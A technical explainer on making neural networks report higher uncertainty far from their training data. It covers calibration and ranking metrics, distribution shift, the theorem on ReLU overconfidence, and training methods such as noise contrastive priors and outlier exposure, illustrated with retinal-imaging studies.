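# Engineering learned models to report high uncertainty where they lack data

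## What does it mean for a model to know that it lacks data?

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that deals with how confident a model should be in its answers. Much of it concerns neural networks' tendency to answer inputs unlike any of their training examples, often as confidently as familiar ones. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to make a network report higher uncertainty where it lacks training data. Hospitals want this so that a person reviews the scans the model is unsure about. Engineers want it for vehicles and robots that will encounter things missing from their training data.

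### An eye scanner missing from the training data

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina, and recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only. One network labels the tissue in the scan, and another uses those labels to make the recommendation. The team had trained the tissue network only on scans from one type of Topcon machine. On 997 new patients scanned with that type, the system got 5.5% of the referrals wrong, which was about as good as the two best specialists in the comparison. On 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Engineering machine, it got 46.6% wrong. The tissue network had labelled differences in the appearance of these scans as extra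 layers of retina.

The last step of a classifier explains why such a failure can come without a warning. The final layer outputs one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for the four referral options are 4, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, and the largest, 0.92, is the model's confidence. The probabilities always sum to one across the listed options, and none of those options is "unlike the training scans". A scan from an unknown machine goes through the same arithmetic as any other, so confidence is high if one of its logits happens to be far above the rest.

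In this case, differences between five copies of the tissue network gave a warning. De Fauw and colleagues had trained five copies because some regions of a scan can be read in several ways, and the copies tend to differ there. On the Heidelberg scans, the five tissue maps differed strongly. The team then added 152 Heidelberg scans to the training set and retrained the tissue network. Errors fell to 4 in 116, or 3.4%, and the five maps now matched on most structures. They still differed in one ambiguous band beneath the retina's pigment layer.

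The disagreement that 152 scans removed reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and shrinks with the right additional data. The disagreement that stayed is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome itself and remains however much data anyone collects. For an outcome $y$ at input $x$, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the division as

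$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid D}(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $\theta$ ranges over the models that are plausible given those data. The aleatoric term averages the noise that each model predicts, and the epistemic term measures how much the models' predictions differ.

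Let $y$ be 1 if a patient needs urgent referral and 0 otherwise, and suppose five equally plausible models each predict the probability that $y = 1$. If all five predict 0.5 for one patient, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If they predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 for a second patient, the average and total variance are the same, but 0.128 of the variance comes from disagreement between the models. More training data would help only with the second patient, but the average prediction doesn't show this difference.

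The division is less clear-cut than the formula suggests. A die roll is random to a model that ignores the physics of the throw but predictable to one that tracks it, so Haußmann and colleagues treat the split as relative to the chosen class of models, with quantum randomness as the exception. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall under either heading, depending on the model class and the input features. In the eye study, the human experts made better referrals when they had the patient's notes and a photograph of the retina as well as the OCT scan, so part of the ambiguity that seemed irreducible from the scan alone could be reduced with other inputs.

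A more important gap for this report is that the epistemic term measures spread only among the models a designer has allowed for. If all of them extrapolate in the same wrong way, there is no spread, so the reported epistemic uncertainty is zero.

### Calibration, ranking and coverage

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of predictions $n_b$ in the bin:

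$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model classifies ten scans. It answers five with confidence 0.9 and gets four right, and answers the other five with confidence 0.6 and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the scans, so the ECE is 0.15. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4 reduces the ECE on these scans to zero, but the same four answers are still wrong. Reporting 0.6 for every scan also reduces it to zero, since six of the ten answers are right, but the confidence scores then can't be used to decide which scans need a second look.

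*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) applies temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, to a classifier of diabetic eye disease. On 366 photographs, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.035 to 0.019, but the classifier still missed 17 diseased eyes and raised 27 false alarms, the same numbers as before scaling.

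Ranking needs its own measure, such as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Papers use the same abbreviation whether the positive cases are diseased eyes, wrong answers or unfamiliar scans, so readers need to check what the score is ranking. In the ten-scan example, suppose the wrong answers are the positives and lower confidence means a higher score. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the higher in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Reporting confidences of 0.8 and 0.4 doesn't change the AUROC, but reporting 0.6 for every scan lowers it to 0.5 because every pair is then tied.

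In selective prediction, the model uses the ranking to answer only the inputs it is least uncertain about. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Accuracy is 60% over all ten scans and rises to 80% at 50% coverage, where the model gives only its five confident answers. The other five scans can go to a person, which is called deferral.

Mardhani tested an output layer designed to report more uncertainty for inputs farther from the training data. Deferring the 73 most uncertain of 366 eye photographs left no missed disease among the rest. On a second collection of eye photographs, the same trained layer missed 616 diseased eyes. Deferring the most uncertain fifth removed only 97 of those misses, while deferring a random fifth would remove about 123. This is a small study by one author using a simplified version of the method, so it is weak evidence against the method. It does show that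 a score can rank errors well on one dataset and no better than chance on another.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

| Goal | Question about each case | Usual measure | A score that succeeds here and fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Does the stated probability match the frequency of being right? | ECE | The average accuracy, reported for every input: ECE of zero, no ranking at all |
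| Spotting unfamiliar inputs | Is this input unlike the training data? | AUROC, unfamiliar against familiar | A detector of the camera model: separates old from new cameras, cannot tell a good answer from a bad one on the same camera |
| Spotting errors | Is this answer wrong? | AUROC, wrong against right, or accuracy at a given coverage | The confidence of an ordinary network: often good at finding errors, weaker at finding unfamiliar inputs |

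The last row is based on a benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary single network was highly competitive in selective prediction, but several methods clearly beat it at telling ImageNet pictures from pictures of textures and from nature photographs. A method's result on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the other.

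An unfamiliar input does not necessarily produce a wrong answer. In *From Canon to Nikon*, Tang (2026) trained small classifiers on the output of a fixed retinal network, using photographs from a Canon camera, and tested them on photographs from a Nikon. AUROC here measures how well a classifier ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones. It barely changed for diabetic retinopathy (0.940 on the Canon and 0.946 on the Nikon), but it fell from 0.864 to 0.690 for hypertensive retinopathy, the damage done by high blood pressure, and from 0.804 to 0.569 for haemorrhage. The Nikon result for haemorrhage is close to guessing, though the margin of error is wide (0.451 to 0.716).

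The Nikon was equally new to all these classifiers. A perfect detector of Nikon images would give a useful warning for hypertensive retinopathy and a needless one for diabetic retinopathy. It is unclear why performance drops for some diseases and not others. *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2020) suggests one possible cause, that a different colour balance can make dust look like a small haemorrhage. But 18.6% of the Nikon images were of inadequate quality, compared with 8.8% of the Canon images, and Tang could not separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality.

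Errors also occur on perfectly familiar inputs. The OCT system's 5.5% all came from the type of scanner it had trained on.

### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The term covers several kinds of change, and a method that detects one kind can miss another.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A blurred camera or more fog than the designers planned for has the same effect. For medical imaging, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro et al., 2019) distinguishes "acquisition shift", a difference in the scanner or protocol,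 from "population shift", a difference in the patients.

Class frequencies can change while each class looks the same as before, but other changes usually accompany this one. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, trained a model on a collection in which about 5% of the photographs showed severe disease and tested it on one with about 18%, taken under different imaging conditions. One standard method produced sets of possible grades meant to contain the true grade 95% of the time overall, but for severe cases in the new collection they contained it 75% of the time.

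The causes are hard to tell apart because a new scanner and a changed disease frequency can alter a model's outputs in similar ways, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out. But they need different remedies. Recalibrating the outputs can correct for a changed disease frequency only if nothing else has changed.

New classes may also appear, such as a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for the European market. Softmax then divides all its probability among the known classes, none of which is correct. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training data contained nothing of its kind. It is "near" OOD if it resembles the training data and "far" OOD if it plainly does not. Near cases are generally harder to detect, according to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*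 (2026).

The worst case for any detector is a change in the relation between input and answer. For example, two clinics may use different grading scales, so the same photograph has a different correct grade in each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that in supervised prediction generally, this relation can change while the inputs look exactly as before. A score computed from the input alone cannot detect the change, because identical inputs get identical scores, so someone has to collect new labels.

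### The problem as AI safety researchers put it in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) listed "robustness to distributional change" among five research problems about accidents. They wanted a model that often performs well on new data and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, for example, did very poorly on noisy ones and was often highly confident in its mistakes. A wrong medical diagnosis could likewise be so confident that nobody flags the case for inspection. They were wary of methods that assume covariate shift, which can fail silently because testing the assumption takes labels from the new setting, and these are scarce or absent.

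*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for nearly the same problem: getting a system to detect and report cases that its training data leave undecided. The paper illustrates it with an old parable in which an army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every Soviet tank in the training pictures is in sunshine and every American tank is under cloud, so the network learns to classify by brightness. Classifying by tank type would also fit the pictures perfectly, but the two rules give different answers for an American tank in sunshine. The goal is a system that would recognize that both rules fit and ask the user which one is meant. A detector of strange-looking images could easily miss the sunlit American tank, because sunshine and American tanks both appear in the training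 set and only the combination is missing.

The two papers set different standards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would count good calibration on noisy and accented speech as a valuable achievement for a speech recogniser. Taylor and colleagues have in mind guarantees such as zero significant mistakes after a certain period, and they consider 95% accuracy insufficient where a single error could do great harm. ECE and AUROC are averages over many cases, so a good score on either cannot show that a system meets that stricter standard.

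### Building ignorance in, or correcting afterwards

Engineers can design or train a network to report high uncertainty where it lacks data. They can train it on artificial unfamiliar inputs, make its output depend on distance from the training data, train several networks and compare their outputs, or learn a probability distribution over the weights instead of one fixed setting. They can also correct a finished network without retraining it, using post-hoc methods such as temperature scaling or computing an unfamiliarity score from the network's internal features.

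Post-hoc methods need little computing and work on networks that someone else trained, but they can use only the information the trained network retains. If the network maps a Heidelberg scan and a Topcon scan to the same internal features, a fault called feature collapse, no calculation on those features can tell the scans apart. Training can in principle prevent that loss, but this takes more computing and sometimes several networks instead of one. The two strategies overlap in places. For example, the Laplace approximation, which Gillis and Trappenberg discuss among the methods that put distributions on weights, can be fitted to a network after training.

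## Why do ordinary networks stay confident far from their training data?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures its errors on the training examples. Inputs unlike those examples don't affect the loss, so two networks can fit the data equally well and behave very differently on such inputs. Their behavior there depends on their architecture and on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

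Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. The networks differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear function each hidden unit applies to its input. All three fitted the curve almost exactly inside that range. Outside it, the network with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, t)$, continued in a straight line. The network with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in the transformers behind today's language models. Its output grew roughly in a straight line in both directions and reached about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000.

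Gradient descent, the standard optimizer, tends not to produce ReLU networks whose outputs bend many times beyond the training data, although such networks are possible in principle. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained ReLU networks along directions leading away from the origin. The lines matched almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99) from just outside the training range.

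### The theorem for ReLU classifiers

In a classifier, these straight lines are the logits, and softmax turns a growing gap between them into growing confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens along almost every ray from the origin. A ray consists of the inputs $\alpha x$ for a fixed $x$ and growing $\alpha$. If $x$ is an image, moving along the ray multiplies every pixel value by the same number.

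The proof has five steps:

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to one affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a matrix and $a$ a constant vector. There are finitely many patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
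2. A ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it later. It therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one unbounded region.
3. In that region, the logit of class $k$ at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The gap between classes $k$ and $l$ is therefore $\alpha \langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle + a_k - a_l$.
4. If no two rows of $V$ are identical, one class $k^*$ has a strictly larger $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ than all the others, except for a set of inputs $x$ with zero volume. Its lead over every other class then grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
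5. The confidence in class $k^*$ is

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-(\alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_{k^*} - a_l)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, along with average and max pooling. It requires only that no two rows in step 4 are identical. The logits $x + 1$ and $x$ violate this condition. Their gap is always 1, so the confidence stays at 0.73 however large $x$ becomes. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine normal training producing such a network, unless its output is constant, and they knew of no way to enforce identical rows during training.

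### A network with two logits

Take a network with one input $x$ and the logits $2x$ and $x$, and suppose all its training examples lie between −2 and 2. For positive $x$, its confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-x})$. That gives 0.73 at $x = 1$ and 0.88 at $x = 2$, the highest confidence within the training range. Confidence keeps rising beyond that range, to 0.993 at $x = 5$ and almost exactly 1 at $x = 20$, which is at least 18 units from every training example.

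Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. Dividing both logits by 3 makes the same rise happen three times as far out. The confidence at $x = 1$ drops to 0.58, but it reaches 0.73 at $x = 3$ and 0.993 at $x = 15$. Refusing to answer below some confidence threshold also fails, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1.

High confidence at $x = 20$ is justified if the true class depends only on whether $x$ is positive. In a related result for regression, Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if its training data cover all directions and are plentiful enough. But the confidence at $x = 20$ would be the same if the true pattern changed at $x = 10$. The training data fit both cases, and the softmax output does not show this ambiguity.

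### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

This behaviour comes from the architecture, and other classifiers behave in the opposite way. A radial-basis-function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the $N$ training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The weight $\alpha_{kl}$ measures how much training point $l$ counts for class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly that point's influence fades with distance. Far from every training point, all the logits are close to zero, so softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$.

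Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let $r_{\min}$ be the distance to the nearest training point and $A$ the largest total difference in weights between two classes, $\max_{r,k} \sum_l |\alpha_{rl} - \alpha_{kl}|$. Every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

$$r_{\min}^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

For example, with four classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, all four probabilities are between 0.24 and 0.26 at any input more than about 2.36 units from the nearest training point. Because this distance depends on $\epsilon$ through a logarithm, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it only to about 2.8.

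An RBF network also has a built-in assumption that nothing learned nearby applies in the region without data. That can be too cautious. Rocha and colleagues built a test from a known mathematical rule in which the training data determined the answer to 56.3% of the distant queries, provided the model had recovered the exact rule. Distance-based scores rated those same queries as the most uncertain. Needless caution is still usually the less harmful error for a system that should hand unfamiliar cases to a person.

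### Unfamiliar images are rarely far away in this sense

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, and it doesn't say how large $\alpha$ must be. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image with $d$ pixel values lies in a bounded box, usually $[0,1]^d$, and a ray leaves that box while $\alpha$ is still finite. The Heidelberg eye scans that misled the referral system had ordinary pixel values. They differed from the Topcon scans in appearance, and multiplying a Topcon scan by 20 would not turn it into a Heidelberg scan.

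Hein and colleagues tested how much of this high confidence remains when inputs are restricted to valid pixel values. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three others. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images, but after the team projected them back into the valid range, each network still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. Training a network to give low confidence on noise raised the factor, from 8.1 to 45.3 on one dataset, for instance, but didn't remove the effect.

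Scaled noise is an artificial test. The same paper also gives average confidences on real image collections that had nothing to do with each network's task. These are small networks from 2018, so the numbers are of historical interest:

| Training images | Confidence on familiar test images | Confidence on unrelated image sets | Confidence on smoothed noise | AUROC, unrelated against familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
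| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.46 | 0.88–1.00 |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85–0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69–0.74 |

A network that spread its probability evenly across all classes would have a confidence of 0.10 in the first three rows and 0.01 in the last. The measured confidences are far higher, but still well below those on familiar images, so confidence alone separated familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well in most cases. The digit network's highest figure, 0.82, is partly legitimate because it comes from handwritten letters, and an "o" can look exactly like a zero.

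Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer an explanation for the drop. As inputs became less like the training data, their networks' outputs tended to drift towards one constant prediction, often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. The pattern held on eight image and text datasets, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Unfamiliar inputs produced internal features that matched the later layers' weights poorly, so the signal shrank as it passed through the network. The output then came mostly from the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input.

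This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a fixed input scaled ever larger. Kang and colleagues instead changed what the images looked like, with alterations such as rotations, blur and sketches. The drift has exceptions. Images altered on purpose to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs further from the constant prediction. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same to a network that estimated age, which predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues could not predict which changes would produce the drift, so although it is useful, it is not a reliable safeguard.

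### Layer normalization and newer networks

The theorem is about piecewise affine networks, and many current networks use smooth activations such as GELU. Smoothness alone makes little difference. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and fades to zero in the other, but a trained network usually contains units that grow in each direction, so its output can grow in both. In experiments by Rocha and colleagues, the outputs of 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit in both directions.

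Normalization makes a larger difference. For each input, layer normalization (layer norm) subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so making all the values 20 times larger barely changes the result. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence can approach 1 only if the gap between logits grows without limit, and that layer norm prevents this by keeping the later layers bounded. Batch normalization, which relies on averages from the training set, may not prevent this growth.

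Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a similar result for regression. In the infinite-width limit, a single layer norm anywhere in a fully connected network trained to convergence keeps its expected output bounded for every training set. Without a layer norm, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. The guarantee depends on the optimizer as well as the architecture, because other weights with the same minimal loss can still give arbitrarily large outputs.

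In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running total, which can carry an unnormalized input past all the internal layer norms. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) showed in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that the output is bounded if the model normalizes this total once more just before the final readout, as standard transformers do. So the theorem's limit does not apply to a standard transformer classifier.

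A bound on the logits can still permit very high confidence. If no gap between logits can exceed $G$, confidence cannot exceed $1/(1 + (K-1)e^{-G})$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For four classes and $G = 10$, that ceiling is 0.9999. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similarly high confidence in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a transformer that answers questions about pictures. Its confidence averaged 0.999 on 2,000 questions, but it got only 55.6% of them right. These were standard benchmark questions, so distance from the training data is an unlikely cause. The way the study combined word probabilities into one confidence may partly explain the high average.

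A bounded output can also be badly wrong. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to continue a function from a few example points, using straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1. When they tested lines with coefficients up to 10, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 27, and predictions levelled off at fixed values regardless of the examples. Retraining without the final normalization removed this limit, but the error was 36. Rocha and colleagues consider bounded but wrong predictions in some respects more dangerous than runaway growth, because a plausible, moderate number arouses less suspicion.

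Other results are more encouraging. *TabPFN* (2025) tests a transformer for tabular data, also called TabPFN, on simple artificial functions. Outside the range of the examples, its stated uncertainty was much better calibrated than that of Gaussian process regression, a classical method whose uncertainty is meant to grow with distance from the data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet and on altered or harder versions of it. The older models (ResNet, ViT and Swin) became extremely overconfident as the images changed more. Three newer models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on familiar images and at most slightly overconfident on changed ones.

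The comparison used altered pictures of known classes, so it doesn't show how the newer networks handle a class they have never seen. Its result also didn't hold on four medical image collections, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whichever generation the networks came from.

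## Can a network be trained to be unsure on made-up unfamiliar inputs?

Ordinary training does nothing to discourage a network from being confident on inputs unlike its training data. The most direct remedy is to add invented unfamiliar inputs to that data and penalise the network for being confident on them. The hard part is choosing those inputs, because the designer doesn't know what inputs the network will receive in use.

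### Noise contrastive priors

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an assumption made before seeing the data. For neural networks it usually concerns the weights, and it is hard to say which distribution of weights amounts to "be unsure about strange inputs". Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, state the assumption in terms of inputs and outputs instead. It has two parts:

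- The input prior describes the unfamiliar inputs. Each one is a training input plus random noise, $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_x^2$. For inputs that are categories, the method randomly switches some of them.
- The output prior describes what the network should answer there, which is a wide distribution, Normal$(\mu_y, \sigma_y^2)$.

The loss adds a penalty to the usual term for fitting the data:

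$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[\ln p(y \mid x, \theta)\bigr] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, p(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, \theta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's weight. The team centred the output prior on the label of the original, noise-free input, so the network is still trained to extrapolate its predictions, but with more uncertainty.

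Suppose the output prior is Normal(0, 1) and the network answers a noised input with Normal(0, 0.1²), which has the right centre but is ten times too narrow. The penalty is

$$\ln\frac{0.1}{1} + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 47$$

KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions would give only about 1.8. For an answer that is three times too wide, the loss above gives 0.65 and the swapped version gives 2.9. The chosen direction therefore penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than excessive caution. However, the derivation in the paper's appendix leads to the opposite direction. Hafner and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in preliminary experiments, but they left the question open.

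A network with a single predicted variance can't distinguish noisy outcomes from missing data. One version of the method separates them by putting a probability distribution on the weights of the last layer. If $h(x)$ is the vector of features from the earlier layers and the last layer's weights follow Normal$(m, S)$, the predicted mean follows

$$\mu(x) \sim \mathrm{Normal}\bigl(m^\top h(x),\; h(x)^\top S\, h(x)\bigr)$$

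The variance of this distribution is the epistemic uncertainty, and a separate output $\sigma^2(x)$ estimates the aleatoric noise. The penalty applies only to the distribution of $\mu(\tilde{x})$. Because the layer is linear, the network can compute the penalty exactly without sampling. The epistemic uncertainty depends on the input only through $h(x)$, so this version is still vulnerable to feature collapse.

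The other version has ordinary weights and an explicit "unfamiliar" output $\pi(x)$, the probability that $x$ is out-of-distribution. Its loss for one training example and its noised copy is

$$-\ln \mathrm{Normal}\bigl(y \mid \mu(x), \sigma^2(x)\bigr) - \ln\bigl(1 - \pi(x)\bigr) - \ln \pi(\tilde{x})$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best value of $\pi(x)$ is $\tilde{p}(x) / (p(x) + \tilde{p}(x))$, where $p$ and $\tilde{p}$ are the densities of real and noised inputs. If training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, real and noised inputs are about equally common in the middle of the data, so $\pi$ is 0.49 there. Just outside the data, every example is a noised one and $\pi$ should be 1. But only about two noised inputs in a million are above 3, so at $x = 10$ the loss has practically no influence on the output.

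Hafner and colleagues were aware of this gap. They hypothesised that teaching a network to be uncertain near the boundary of its training data is enough, because the uncertainty would spread to everything beyond.

### Few labels and few inputs

The experiments mostly concern active learning, in which a model starts with a few labelled examples and picks the next ones to label. A good model picks inputs with high epistemic uncertainty and low noise, because labelling those improves it the most.

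In the first task, a network learned a gently sloping sine wave from labels available only in two bands of the input. Each model started with 10 labels and added one every 1,000 training epochs, and the team averaged the results over 20 random seeds. On the unseen points, both versions of the method beat a Bayesian network with an ordinary prior on its weights, which beat a plain network. The measure was negative log predictive density (NLPD), which is low when a model gives high probability to the true outcomes. In a related set of runs, the Bayesian network scored 10.3 and the plain network scored about 130 million, because the plain network gave almost no probability to many of the true values.

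The other task is to predict flight delays from eight facts about each flight. The 100,000 test flights all took place after the 700,000 training flights. Models again started with 10 labels and added 10 at a time, and the team repeated this 10 times. The Bayesian network fitted the labelled flights about equally well with and without the noise contrastive prior. On the later flights, the version without the prior overfitted and its NLPD kept getting worse, while the version with it had a much lower NLPD and the smallest errors of any model.

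Hafner and colleagues repeated the flight task with noise variances from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that the size of the noise mattered less than one might expect. The Bayesian version reduced the prediction error at every variance and had the best NLPD at those below 0.6. On the sine wave, however, it needed a noise variance of at least 0.3 to work consistently.

When the networks were trained on all 700,000 flights, the prior didn't help. NLPD was 4.38 with and without it, and the typical error was 24.71 minutes with it and 24.59 without. This is expected, since few test flights are unfamiliar to a model trained on so many. The network with the prior beat earlier published results, but so did the ordinary Bayesian network. The prior helped when data were scarce, and both tasks had very few input variables, with one for the sine wave and eight for the flights.

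### Noise does not look like another photograph

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value moves the photograph a distance of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$, which varies by only about 1% from one draw to the next. The noisy copies of a training photograph therefore lie in a thin shell around it, in random directions, and hardly any of those directions lead to another natural photograph. A network trained to be unsure on these copies can learn to recognise only the speckle.

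Hein and colleagues, who proved the theorem about high confidence far from the data, also trained classifiers on batches that were half noise images. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the rest were uniform noise. The team blurred both kinds to give them some larger structure. The loss penalised the logarithm of the network's highest class probability on the noise images. In a worst-case variant, the training procedure changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to search for the version that makes the network most confident, then penalises the network's confidence on that version.

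For the network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC for telling unfamiliar from familiar images was as follows:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Noise images | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Photographs of 100 other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| Other ImageNet classes | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
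| Blurred noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

Noise training helped a great deal with house numbers but did nothing for other photographs, which are the unfamiliar inputs a photograph classifier is more likely to meet. It didn't increase the error rate, which was 8.87% with ordinary training, 8.87% with noise images and 8.44% with the worst-case variant.

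Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, got an even less encouraging result from noised copies of training images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of unfamiliar input no better than before. Their alternative, outlier exposure, uses a large collection of real images or texts that have nothing to do with the task. The loss is

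$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

The second term is smallest when all $K$ classes get the same probability. With four classes, its minimum is 1.39. It rises to 2.83 for a prediction with logits 4, 1, 0 and 0, which has a confidence of 0.92.

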